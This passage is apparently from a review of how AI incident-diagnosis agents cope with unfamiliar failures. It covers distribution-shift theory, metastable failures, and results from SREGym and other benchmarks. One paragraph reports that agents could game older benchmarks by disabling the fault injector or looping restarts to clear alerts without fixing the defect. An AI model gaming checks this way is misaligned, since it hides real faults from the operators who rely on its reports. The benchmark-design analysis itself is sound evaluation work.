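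An operator can estimate the first two terms, using past incidents for the old error and telemetry alone, without diagnoses, for d. Training a second classifier to tell old readings from new ones gives a closely related distance. The better the classifier separates them, the further the telemetry has moved. But λ depends on the true causes of new incidents.

At the invented company, "database" was the better guess before the migration whether or not the symptom appeared, so the agent always gave that answer and was wrong in 10 per cent of incidents. The migration changed the frequency of the symptom by 15 percentage points, so ½ d is 15 per cent. The best single rule for both periods is still to answer "database" every time. It is wrong in 10 per cent of old incidents and 60 per cent of new ones, so λ is 70 per cent. The limit is therefore 10 + 15 + 70 = 95 per cent, and the true error of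 60 per cent is within it. However, an operator could have measured only the first two terms, which add up to 25 per cent.

When the relation between telemetry and faults changes, the limit can become useless. Suppose database and network faults trade places, like the cats and dogs in the earlier example, while the telemetry stays the same, so that d is zero. A rule that was wrong in 5 per cent of old incidents is now wrong in 95 per cent of new ones, yet the terms an operator can measure, the old error rate and d, add up to only 5 per cent. Any rule's error rates on old and new incidents now add up to 100 per cent, so λ is 1 and the limit is 105 per cent. That limit rules out nothing, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

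Ben-David and colleagues expect the change in labelling to be small in practice. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter applied to a new user, because people largely agree on what spam is. The assumption is much riskier for a service whose retry policy changed last week.

A cleverer algorithm cannot remove the problem if it has labels for old cases but not for new ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, even under covariate shift, no such method is guaranteed to succeed on the basis of similar inputs on their own, or of the existence of one rule that works well in both settings on its own. Giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones is a popular remedy, but it can greatly improve results on one task and badly damage them on another, even when the two tasks look the same in the training data.

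More history doesn't help much either. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related limit in which one term shrinks as the number of past cases grows, but the terms for changed inputs and changed labelling do not.

Confirmed diagnoses from the new system do help. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a learner that gives weight α to its error on new cases and 1 − α to its error on old ones. The gap between this weighted error and the true error on new cases is at most

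(1 − α) × (½ d + λ)

As α approaches 1, the gap disappears, but the learner then depends on very few cases. After a migration, a few incidents that engineers have diagnosed may therefore be more informative than a much larger number of old records. The theorems show that an operations agent's good record in the old system cannot guarantee its success in the new one. They do not show that the agent must fail, because it can also gather evidence during an incident.

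### Why unfamiliar incidents keep coming

Unfamiliar incidents can make up a growing share of the total as a company gains experience, because engineers repair known faults. Suppose that 80 of a company's 100 incidents in a quarter are repeats and 20 are new. If engineers eliminate half of the repeats and new incidents arrive at the same rate, the next quarter has 40 repeats and 20 new incidents. The service has become more reliable, but the unfamiliar share has risen from 20 to 33 per cent. An agent's overall accuracy could therefore fall over a year even if both the agent and the service improved.

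Releases also introduce new faults. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), the study of the 22 failures mentioned earlier, attributes about 45 per cent of the triggers to engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations or code, and to undetected bugs. About 35 per cent of the incidents involved a spike in load. Just under half had more than one trigger, so familiar events can combine into an unfamiliar incident. These figures cover only one class of severe failure and don't show how often releases cause incidents in general.

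Safeguards can also cause new failures when they interact. A company adds retries, caches, automatic scaling and standby servers, each sensible on its own. Twenty safeguards form 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more. Most pairs are harmless, but engineers rarely test them all under every load. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied the gaming platform's failure using an internal report written after the incident, and they consider the fault hard to find without one. An agent's own repairs can also change the system.

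#### Estimating the chance of a new kind

There is a simple way to estimate how often the next incident will be of a new kind. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N incidents include n₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

If 30 of 200 incidents were each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15 per cent. This is the chance that an incident picked at random from the 200 would have been of a new kind if it had come after the other 199.

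This gives an agent some reason to keep part of its probability for causes not on its list. If the invented agent had set aside 15 per cent for unknown causes before the migration, and assumed that these produce the symptom half the time, its confidence in "database" would have been 82 per cent instead of 95.

The estimate depends on how broadly each kind of incident is defined. Few incidents are new if "memory leak" is one kind, but nearly all are if every leak in every version is a separate kind. The estimate is also too low if the company records repeated alerts from a single fault as separate incidents. Above all, the argument assumes that the order of the incidents doesn't matter, which requires that their source not change.

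A company can test that assumption on its own records. If the source is unchanging, the 30 one-off kinds should be scattered at random through the 200 incidents, with about 15 in each half. If 24 of them fall in the later half, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand times. New kinds have probably become more common, which would make the 15 per cent estimate too low. The estimate measures only how much of the old system the company has yet to see, so even with an equal split, it would not cover new causes that a future migration can add.

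### How a metastable failure outlasts its trigger

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes metastable failures as outliers that nothing in the past points to. These failures are especially hard for an agent that relies on history, because it may learn the wrong repair from past cases.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small example:

1. A service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700.
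2. Other work on the same machines interferes and cuts its capacity to 600. This is the trigger.
3. Requests time out and clients send them again, so the load rises to 1,400.
4. The interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000.
5. The load stays at 1,400, because requests still time out and clients still repeat them.

At step 5, every machine is healthy, and only the feedback between timeouts and retries keeps the service down. Stopping the interference therefore does not end the failure, just as a rollback might not end the payment incident.

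Huang and colleagues calculate when a service is safe from this. Let C be its normal capacity, w_L the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C the largest factor by which feedback can divide the capacity. The service always recovers once the trigger is gone if its normal load is below

C_stable = C / (w_L × w_C)

In the example, feedback doubles the load but does not change the capacity, so the threshold is 1,000 / 2 = 500 requests per second. At 700 requests per second, the service is in what Bronson and colleagues call a vulnerable state, meaning that it works normally but may not recover from a temporary overload. The duration of the trigger also matters, because the service still recovers if engineers end the interference before retries have multiplied the load by 1,000/700, or about 1.43.

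Suppose the same service received only 450 requests per second a year ago, and worse interference cut its capacity to 400. Retries would have raised the load to 900. Once capacity returned to 1,000, the service would have recovered without further help. The agent's records would contain a case in which finding and stopping the interference restored the service. A year later, milder interference causes a failure that the same repair does not fix. Traffic has grown past the threshold since then, but nothing broke when it did, so the agent had no incident to learn from.

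Some real services recover once the trigger of a failure is gone, while others keep failing. One database cluster in Huang and colleagues' collection was running at 10 to 30 per cent of capacity and recovered by itself after the trigger ended, despite a large surge and heavy retries. At Amazon Web Services in December 2021, a planned expansion set off a hidden bug that overloaded the network. Connections timed out, clients retried, and the outage lasted 9.3 hours. Huang and colleagues count at least four metastable failures among 15 major AWS outages over a decade.

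Companies accept systems that are vulnerable to overload because they are cheaper. A database that can handle 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90 per cent of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers time out, and the cache stays empty because it refills only from successful answers.

Feedback can reduce capacity as well as raise load. At Twitter, an internal test during a busy day filled a service's queues. The longer queues used more memory, so the program spent more time reclaiming it, which slowed the service and made the queues longer still. Performance stayed below target for many minutes after the test, until engineers restarted the service. An agent would have found heavy memory use and long pauses, much as in the payment incident, but there was no faulty release to roll back.

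Huang and colleagues found that many engineers begin by fixing the trigger, probably because they think it is the root cause. Engineers reduced the load to break the feedback loop in more than half of the incidents, but it's hard to know how much to reduce it. In the worked example, cutting the load from 700 requests per second to 600 would fail because retries would still produce 1,200, but cutting it to below 500 would work. This threshold depends on the retry policy. Allowing two retries per request instead of one would lower it to 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe.

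Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the retry loop is only part of the cause. In their simulation, a server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30, and clients retry every four steps. The server recovers from a small surge but not from a large one, after which it spends much of its effort answering repeats of requests it has already served. The order in which it processes requests allows the load to grow while useful capacity shrinks. Putting original requests ahead of retries can prevent the failure without making clients wait longer between attempts. The diagnosis matters because blaming retries alone leads to the standard response of cutting traffic, when changing the order of work could solve the problem without turning customers away.

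Either way, under the definition used here, the retry policy and the order of work are root causes along with the trigger, although neither is a recent change or a broken component. Both were in place before the interference began, and an operator could have changed them.

The evidence on real failures is biased toward severe outages, because those are mainly what companies publish reports on. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public reports and found 21 cases, to which they added the one from Twitter. Some of the reports were so vague that the researchers could call the failure only plausibly metastable. The cases show that metastable failures recur at large companies and can last for days, but not what share of all incidents they make up.

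Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed Bronson and colleagues' paper on his blog, thinks it overstates how new the idea is, because similar problems have long been known in control engineering, health care and operations research. If so, a language model's training data probably describes the mechanism, even if no record from the company using the model mentions it. An agent must still recognise the mechanism in unfamiliar telemetry and work out how close a particular service is to the threshold. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem with queueing models, simulations and emulated services, which let engineers predict the dangerous conditions before an outage. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) deliberately reproduces the mechanism to test agents, using a hotel-booking application with a 50-millisecond connection timeout,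 30 retries and 3,000 requests per second, which collapses after a brief strain on the processors.

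## Tests of agents on unfamiliar failures

The hotel-booking application is one of several services in SREGym, a set of 90 problems that Clark and colleagues built to test operations agents on live systems. An agent in SREGym can query the system, change it and watch the result, as it could in production. Some of the problems come from older benchmarks, and others involve kinds of failure that those benchmarks lack. Comparing agents' scores on the two groups gives an idea of how much worse they do when the failure is new.

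### How SREGym breaks a system and scores the repair

The services include a social network, an online shop and a railway ticket office made of 40 small programs. They run on Kubernetes, software that places programs on machines and restarts them when they crash. Clark and colleagues create a problem by introducing a real defect, such as a wrong network port, a buggy release or a damaged disk sector. They have 50 types of fault and 139 programs to put them in. Not every fault fits every program, but they count 3,623 workable combinations, of which the 90 problems use only 2.5 per cent.

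Some older benchmarks instead imitate the symptoms of a fault. They might slow down a processor with a special tool, so that the only true repair is to switch off the tool. In two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can also exploit the test by finding and disabling the program that injects the fault. A simple loop that keeps restarting programs clears the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. SREGym hides its fault-injecting programs from the agent and checks the system itself rather than the alerts.

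Half of the runs also include background noise, meaning disturbances that have nothing to do with the fault and go away on their own. For example, a program may crash and restart, or another job may take up a machine's processor. SREGym starts two randomly chosen disturbances every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes.

An agent has 30 minutes for each problem. It first submits a written diagnosis and then, without learning whether the diagnosis was right, tries to repair the system. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the diagnosis with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three ask whether the agent found the component where the fault began, three whether it identified what went wrong there, and three whether it correctly described which components were involved and how. The diagnosis passes if

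(number of yes answers) / 9 ≥ 7/9

A diagnosis that gets all three questions in one group wrong can score at most 6/9, so it fails.

Sonnet 4.6's grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 diagnoses. However, two of the agents it grades also run on Sonnet 4.6, and language models sometimes rate their own answers higher. Any such bias should affect familiar and new problems alike, so it matters more for ranking the agents than for measuring how much worse each one does on new problems.

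Programs test the repair, for instance by checking whether users' requests succeed again. In the metastable problems, they keep checking for a while because the service may fail again. A run counts as an end-to-end success only if the agent's diagnosis and repair are both correct.

Clark and colleagues tested four pairs of agent and model. They paired STRATUS, which can undo its own changes, with Sonnet 4.6 and separately with Kimi K2.5. The other two pairs used general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each pair attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it.

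### Familiar and new kinds of failure

Clark and colleagues took 34 of the problems directly from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Most of these have a single fault in an application. Another 43 involve similar faults in other applications or components. The remaining 13 are kinds of failure that the older benchmarks do not contain, including disk errors and metastable failures. The table shows end-to-end success without noise.

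| Agent and model | Ported problems (34) | Similar faults elsewhere (43) | New kinds of failure (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |

The middle column helps to rule out memorisation as an explanation. The older benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen their problems in training. Agents that had only memorised the answers should have done worse when the same kinds of fault appeared in other places, but three pairs did slightly better and the fourth lost only five percentage points. The agents can apply what they know about these faults in a new setting, which fits the earlier finding by Gopal and Krishnan that rules about types of fault carried over to a second deployment.

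The three stronger pairs scored 33 to 46 points lower on the new kinds of failure than on the ported problems, mostly because their diagnoses were worse. Codex diagnosed 76.5 per cent of the ported problems correctly but only 25.6 per cent of the new ones, and Claude Code fell from 74.5 to 38.5 per cent. Claude Code still repaired 74.4 per cent of the new problems, compared with 71.6 per cent of the ported ones, so it must have repaired some failures that it had misdiagnosed.

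### Whether unfamiliarity explains the fall

The new failures may simply be harder. Each metastable problem combines a trigger, such as a bad retry policy, with a limit on processor time or memory that makes the service vulnerable. The limit produces no error messages, and an agent can find it only by reading the configuration. The scoring is also effectively stricter, because a complete diagnosis must include both the trigger and the limit. Engineers might do worse on these problems too, and without their scores on the same 90 problems, it's hard to say how much of the drop in agents' scores is due to difficulty.

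These failures are also new only in that the older benchmarks lack them. Disks have been failing for decades, and the models' training data almost certainly covers such failures. The results therefore show that an agent can miss a cause that its model could probably explain if asked, which is arguably more worrying for operators than missing an unknown one. They do not show what happens when an agent meets a cause that is absent from everything it learned.

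Thirteen problems is also a very small sample. Each problem accounts for nearly eight percentage points of the score, and each pair made only 39 attempts across all thirteen. The next table gives the number of successful attempts, along with success on the ported problems under noise.

| Agent and model | New kinds, no noise | New kinds, with noise | Ported problems, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
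| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 39 | 4 of 39 | 45.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 39 | 27.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 39 | 19 of 39 | 52.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6 of 39 | 7 of 39 | 51.0% |

Claude Code did much better on the new failures with noise than without. With noise, it succeeded 19 times (48.7 per cent), almost matching its score on the ported problems. Unrelated disturbances should not make a diagnosis easier, so the most likely explanation is chance. If all the attempts were independent, a gap of eight or more successes would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and with four pairs to compare, one such result is not very surprising. The whole gain could also have come from only three problems.

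If noise makes no real difference to these 13 problems, averaging the two conditions is reasonable. Claude Code's success rate then drops from 56 per cent on the ported failures to 38 per cent on the new ones, a gap of 18 points instead of 33. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 still drops from 54 to 14 per cent, and Codex from 54 to 17.

The three attempts at one problem tend to have similar results, so it is safer to count them as a single observation. The noise-free drops for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 and for Codex are then still more than three times their standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. Claude Code's drop is about twice its standard error without noise, and about equal to it when the two conditions are averaged. The drop is therefore well supported for the first two and uncertain for Claude Code. STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 scored so low on the ported problems that its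 score could not fall much further.

### What noise does to a familiar fault

The effect of noise on familiar faults is cleaner evidence, because the faults stay the same and only their surroundings change. On the 43 problems with similar faults elsewhere, Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell from 81.4 to 62.8 per cent when there was noise from unrelated problems occurring at the same time. Codex fell from 78.3 to 62.8 per cent, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 from 62.8 to 55.0, and STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 from 46.5 to 43.4. In the notation used earlier, noise changes P(x | y), the telemetry that accompanies a given cause.

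Across all 90 problems, noise reduced correct diagnoses for every pair:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis: no noise / noise | Successful repair: no noise / noise | Both: no noise / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
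| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

Repair held up better, except for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time when there was noise. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was investigating.

Production is probably harder for agents than SREGym. SREGym's noise consists mainly of short crashes and busy machines, and leaves out unusual traffic, partial network failures and slow deterioration. Its largest application has 40 services, whereas a big internet company may run thousands, which gives an agent far more places to find an irrelevant anomaly.

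### Newer models

Clark and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026 but kept the same four pairs, and more capable models have appeared since those were chosen. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has used SREGym to test Scout 1.0, a model it trained specifically to investigate incidents. Datadog claims that Scout is competitive with leading models on SREGym and costs less to run, Sugue (2026) reports in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*. The article gives no success rates and does not separate familiar failures from new ones, so there is little evidence in it of whether the gap has narrowed.

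Somewhat newer models have scores on ITBench-AA, a different benchmark in which agents investigate recorded snapshots of incidents. Hugging Face's *itbench aa* explains that an answer scores zero if it omits any true root cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it names that are root causes. On 27 May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.7 first with 47 per cent, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with about 46.

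These figures are not comparable with SREGym's, and they don't separate familiar incidents from unfamiliar ones. They do suggest that investigating for longer is not enough to make up for a poor search. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30 per cent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns. According to Artificial Analysis, some long investigations scored badly because the model also named components that had contributed to the incident but were not its root cause.

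### How the agents went wrong

Clark and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause and stop looking for others.

One problem removes the setting that gives the online shop's front end the address of the shopping-cart service. STRATUS scanned the system, found a suspiciously low memory limit of 20 mebibytes on the product catalogue, and changed it. The limit was unrelated to the failure, and the cart stayed broken. Claude Code focused on the software that collects traces. Neither agent inspected the front end in any of its runs. In the run that Clark and colleagues describe, Codex started from the failing cart requests, followed them to the front end, and restored the missing address. Codex may have been no more thorough than the others, because starting from the failing requests led it to the right anomaly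 first.

Acting on the first clear anomaly saves time in a quiet system with one ordinary fault, because that anomaly is usually the fault itself. It misleads the agent when something harmless is easier to notice than the real cause. The agent behaves the same way in unfamiliar incidents, but the habit works less often there.

Agents sometimes chose the wrong cause even when they had evidence for the right one. In another problem, Clark and colleagues set a wrong password on a database, and the program that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed a memory shortage because the memory limits were low. But they had also seen that the program could reach the database over the network and then failed to connect to the database software, which points to a rejected login and is hard to explain by a lack of memory. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a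 possible cause and still settled on memory.

#### A disk that could not be read

In the disk problem, a damaged disk intermittently fails to return data, and databases on that machine crash with an input/output error. Claude Code, Codex, and STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 each tried it three times without noise. No diagnosis earned more than two of the nine possible points, and all of them scored zero for identifying what had gone wrong. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic, or an application that handled errors badly. None suggested examining the disk or reading the operating system's messages about it, a standard step for an engineer who sees such an error.

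How the agents searched may help explain this. Between 60 and 72 per cent of their actions were read-only Kubernetes commands, and two of those commands, one for the state of programs and one for their logs, made up about 87 per cent of the reading. These commands work well for finding a wrong setting or a crashed program, but they show much less about the underlying hardware. The agents made about 19 to 28 such reads before first changing the system, so they did investigate, but they mostly looked at software.

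#### Half of a metastable failure

In the metastable problems, agents reliably found the trigger, which was visible in traces and settings. They almost never found the resource limit that made the service vulnerable. Codex found it in one run but dismissed the trigger as a consequence. No agent explained how the trigger and the limit interacted.

In another run, the fault was a setting that made programs reclaim memory far too often on machines with little spare capacity. The agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and another service, although that service answered in microseconds. It concluded that somebody had added a network rule delaying traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. There was no such rule, and the agent never looked at the memory setting. Engineers often use such rules to simulate a slow network in tests, so the agent may have mistaken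 the incident for a familiar test.

### The same errors in other studies

Two larger studies examined how agents reason about incidents. Neither separates familiar incidents from unfamiliar ones, but they can show whether the errors seen in SREGym also occur elsewhere.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) simplified the task as far as they could by extracting the alerts in advance, giving the model a map of the system, and asking it for a ranked list of causes. The 300 faults came from two demonstration systems, one of them the online market in OpenRCA. They tested six open models, with between 3 and 104 billion parameters, using different formats and procedures, for a total of 48,000 runs. Even so, the best result for naming both the right component and the right type of fault within three guesses was 36 per cent on one system and 9 per cent on the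 other.

Riddell and colleagues classified the errors by reading 30 answers closely, drafting a list, and revising it over seven more rounds of 20 answers each. The final list has 16 types of error. Some could spoil any argument, such as inventing evidence or settling on one explanation too soon. Others are specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component that reports a problem instead of the one that causes it. The rest concern how the investigation is carried out, such as keeping a belief after a later query contradicts it. GPT-5 then searched 3,073 records for these errors, and its labels agreed closely with those of two researchers on a sample of 30.

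In one of their experiments, withholding the alerts drawn from traces usually improved accuracy, by up to 6 or 7 percentage points for fully correct answers. The models tended to follow the calls between services, which traces record, and to ignore other relations, such as which machine a service runs on. The agents in SREGym made a similar mistake when they looked for the disk fault in the connections between programs.

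Their models are much weaker than those in SREGym, which clearly explains some of the failures. When asked to write a plan and then carry it out, the two smallest models failed to complete the procedure in 77 and 87 per cent of runs. Such errors should become rarer as models improve.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied 5,000 investigations by nine agent designs on 500 incidents. All nine used the same Qwen model, and one design also ran with Sonnet 4.6. For each incident, the researchers reconstructed the path the fault took from its source to the symptom. This let them check whether an agent had searched along that path, which a score for the final answer does not show.

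In successful investigations, agents used what they found to choose the next query, while in failed ones they drifted to unrelated services or repeated superficial queries. In one example, the agent reached the faulty service after 37 steps but never looked at its metrics. It went back to the symptom and named the affected service as the cause. Lu and colleagues also found that agents could name the right service but not explain how the fault had spread, and that accuracy fell as the fault's path grew longer.

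They sort the errors behind wrong answers into three groups: leaving out evidence, misreading it, and drawing conclusions without it. The table compares some errors from the three studies.

| Error | Clark and colleagues | Riddell and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling too early on one cause | Seen in every agent tested | Listed as anchoring bias | Not a separate family |
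| Blaming the place where the symptom appears | Disk fault attributed to the application | Listed as confused provenance | Affected service named as the cause |
| Having good evidence and not using it | Password command seen, memory blamed | Listed as failure to update belief | Part of the omitted-evidence family |

The second and third errors appear in all three studies, across models from several companies and of very different sizes. Two of the studies explicitly identify settling too early, which may also explain some of the omitted evidence in the third. All three errors are therefore unlikely to be quirks of a single model. The studies don't establish how common each error is, because they define their categories differently.

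#### The model or the design around it

When different models make the same error in the same agent design, the design might be the cause. Lu and colleagues found some support for this, as the mix of errors was more similar between different models in the same design than between different designs. They also mention a study by Kim and colleagues, who tested a single OpenRCA agent design with several models. Such a study can show which errors remain when the model changes, but it can't show on its own that the design causes them, because the models may also share weaknesses from similar training. To separate these causes, researchers have to vary the design as well.

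SREGym varies both the model and the agent, though only a little. Overall, without noise, STRATUS succeeded end to end in 54.8 per cent of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 27.4 per cent with Kimi K2.5. Switching from STRATUS to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.6's success rate only to 60.7 per cent. In this comparison, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' findings, since the model may largely determine how often an agent fails while the agent's design influences how it fails.

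To test whether correcting these errors helps, Lu and colleagues added two safeguards to existing agents, one to keep the investigation tied to evidence and one to verify the diagnosis. On two further benchmarks, the errors became rarer, and the share of incidents in which the agent named the right service rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, the model and the benchmark. The errors can therefore be at least partly corrected without a new model. Because the gains varied so widely, an operator can't assume that a safeguard that works well on one system will help as much on another.

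## Fixed procedures, free investigation and stronger models

Most published diagnostic agents have a good deal of procedure built in. The program around the model controls which telemetry the model reads, in what order, and when it stops, much as a runbook does for an engineer. When such an agent misses a cause, the model may have reasoned badly, or it may never have received the evidence because of the procedure. Bi, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026) by running 15 methods on the same 90 incidents.

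### Fifteen methods on the same incidents

The incidents come from eight public datasets, and Bi and colleagues call the collection RCAtlas. Each method receives telemetry from the incident and a period before it, a list of the system's components, and the incident's time span. It returns a ranked list of suspected root causes. The main score is the share of cases in which the top-ranked suspect is a true root cause.

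Three of the methods are simple harnesses that do not prescribe any of the model's calls. Codex lets the model write and run its own analysis code, and the SQL agent lets it write its own database queries. In the one-shot harness, a program instead selects the metrics that changed, adds log patterns, traces and events, and sends everything to the model in a single call.

Five are published agents with more procedure built in, and the other seven use statistics or causal graphs without a language model. The table shows all the language-model methods and the best and worst of the seven others.

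| Method | How it investigates | Prescribed share of model calls | Root cause named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model writes its own code | 0% | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | The model writes its own queries | 0% | 72.8% |
| One-shot | The model reasons over one large package | 0% | 65.3% |
| FoA | A written procedure sets the steps | 51% | 53.3% |
| RCAgent | The model chooses some steps, the program adds fixed analyses | 35% | 49.3% |
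| RCA-Agent | A controller that never sees the data directs a code writer | 29% | 43.3% |
| DecompRCA | The program picks up to 15 suspects, the model reorders them | 100% | 28.5% |
| mABC | Several model roles follow the chain of calls and vote | at least 10% | 15.6% |
| NSigma | Ranks metrics by how far they rose | none used | 38.9% |
| RCD | Infers a causal graph | none used | 5.9% |
| Random order | | none used | 5.5% |

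The language-model scores are averages over three mid-tier models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Codex did not run on Haiku, and mABC did not run on DeepSeek. This makes Codex's average slightly too high for a fair comparison, since on Luna it scored about the same as the SQL agent (68.9 and 68.5 per cent). Codex and the SQL agent both beat the best published agent on every model they shared with it, by 14 to 24 percentage points, which is too large a gap to be explained by the choice of cases.

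Freedom to investigate can't be the whole reason for the simple harnesses' success. The one-shot harness doesn't let the model choose any queries, yet it beat every published agent on average. Its lead on Luna could be chance. For many incidents, it seems to be enough that the model sees a broad selection of evidence at once. Queries help with the rest. Over three runs with Luna, the one-shot harness failed every time on 26 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 to 16 per cent for the two harnesses that let the model query for more evidence.

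The share of prescribed calls also predicts accuracy poorly among the published agents. FoA prescribes more than RCA-Agent and was still more accurate. A procedure's omissions probably matter more than its number of steps. DecompRCA's program included the true cause among its candidates in only 57.8 per cent of cases, so no model could have scored higher than that by reordering them.

Methods without a language model did well where the faulty component's own metrics showed the fault. NSigma was right in 62 per cent of the 34 cases in which a component had run out of a resource, close to the result for the one-shot harness on Luna. In 33 cases involving errors, outages, wrong settings or broken network links, where the evidence is in logs, traces and events, NSigma was right in 15 per cent. The SQL agent and Codex, using Luna, were right in 67 per cent of those cases.

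Huang and colleagues had already found a similar order when they compared general coding agents with specialised ones for OpsHarness. Across four models, the general agents were right in 36.1 per cent of cases, RCA-Agent in 17.9 per cent and mABC in 5.6 per cent. But on OpenRCA, the benchmark RCA-Agent was designed for, it beat the general agent with two of the four models. On RCAEval, its accuracy fell to 5.1 per cent, while that of the general agents held at 38.0 per cent. The model was the same, but a distribution shift had made the choices RCA-Agent's designers built into the program out of date.

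### The service that stopped receiving calls

One of the 90 incidents occurred in a demonstration online shop, where the cart service calls an inventory service. The shop runs on Kubernetes, which gives each service an address and sends requests for that address to running copies of the service. A fault left the inventory address with no matching copies, so every call from the cart was refused. The cart produced many errors, which appeared on the shop's front end, but inventory recorded none because no requests reached it.

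Bi and colleagues traced how several methods handled this case, using Luna for all the agents. The SQL agent counted failing calls, which led it to the cart. It then searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines recording failed connections from the cart to inventory. Before blaming inventory, it checked how many requests that service was receiving. Inventory had been receiving about 1,450 requests a minute, but only 109 arrived in the first 30 seconds of the fault, and none after that.

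Codex began more broadly. Its third command compared every metric of every component before and during the fault, and the output included the refused connections. It then lined up the logs from around the start of the fault, which showed that inventory was serving requests until 01:59:22 and the refusals began at 01:59:23. It named inventory after seven commands. The one-shot harness also named inventory in all three of its runs, because its package included a log pattern that had gone from 43 lines to 609.

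FoA identified the cart as the cause. It was designed to select a procedure using the fault type stated in the alert, but Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have revealed the answer. FoA therefore described the problem as a "microservice incident" and matched it to a general procedure that never reads logs. The agent's check for whether the investigation was complete accepted the cart in the first round.

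mABC made the same mistake by another route. It started from an alert at 02:03 and followed the calls downwards from the front end. By then inventory was receiving no calls, so there was no trail leading to it. Two statistical methods, NSigma and BARO, looked for the metrics that had risen most. Inventory's request count had collapsed, which to an engineer is a glaring symptom, but their formulas placed it 372nd of 373.

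The same model found the cause in three harnesses and missed it in two, so the decisive weakness in this incident was in the harnesses. It is less clear how often this happens. The incident comes from a dataset called RCA-100, and across its 12 incidents FoA scored best, with 72.2 per cent against 66.7 per cent for Codex. The difference means little with so few cases, but it shows that a procedure that fails badly on one incident may work well on others in the same dataset.

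Nobody has yet removed the prescribed steps from one agent and tested it again with everything else unchanged, which would settle the matter. The published agents differ from the simple harnesses in more than their prescribed steps. RCA-Agent, for example, discards very long outputs after two attempts, and Luna lost 16 per cent of its code-running steps that way. Bi and colleagues also had to rebuild three of the five agents from their descriptions, and FoA ran without the fault type it was designed to receive. Withholding the fault type is a fair way to test unfamiliar incidents, since an alert seldom names the cause of a new failure, but a less fair way to measure how FoA performs in the setting it was built for.

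Bi and colleagues recommend giving the model procedures as optional guidance. This fits the experiment by Gopal and Krishnan described earlier, in which rules about what evidence means helped an agent, but the five steps it was told to follow did not appear to.

### A stronger model and more reasoning

The simple harnesses leave most of the work to the model, so their results depend heavily on which model is used. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named the root cause first.

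| Model | Codex | SQL agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 68.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 78.9% | 75.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 74.4% | 64.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | not run | 82.2% |

MiMo is rated about as highly as DeepSeek Flash on general tests but did much worse here, partly because it left between 4 and 21 of the 90 cases unfinished.

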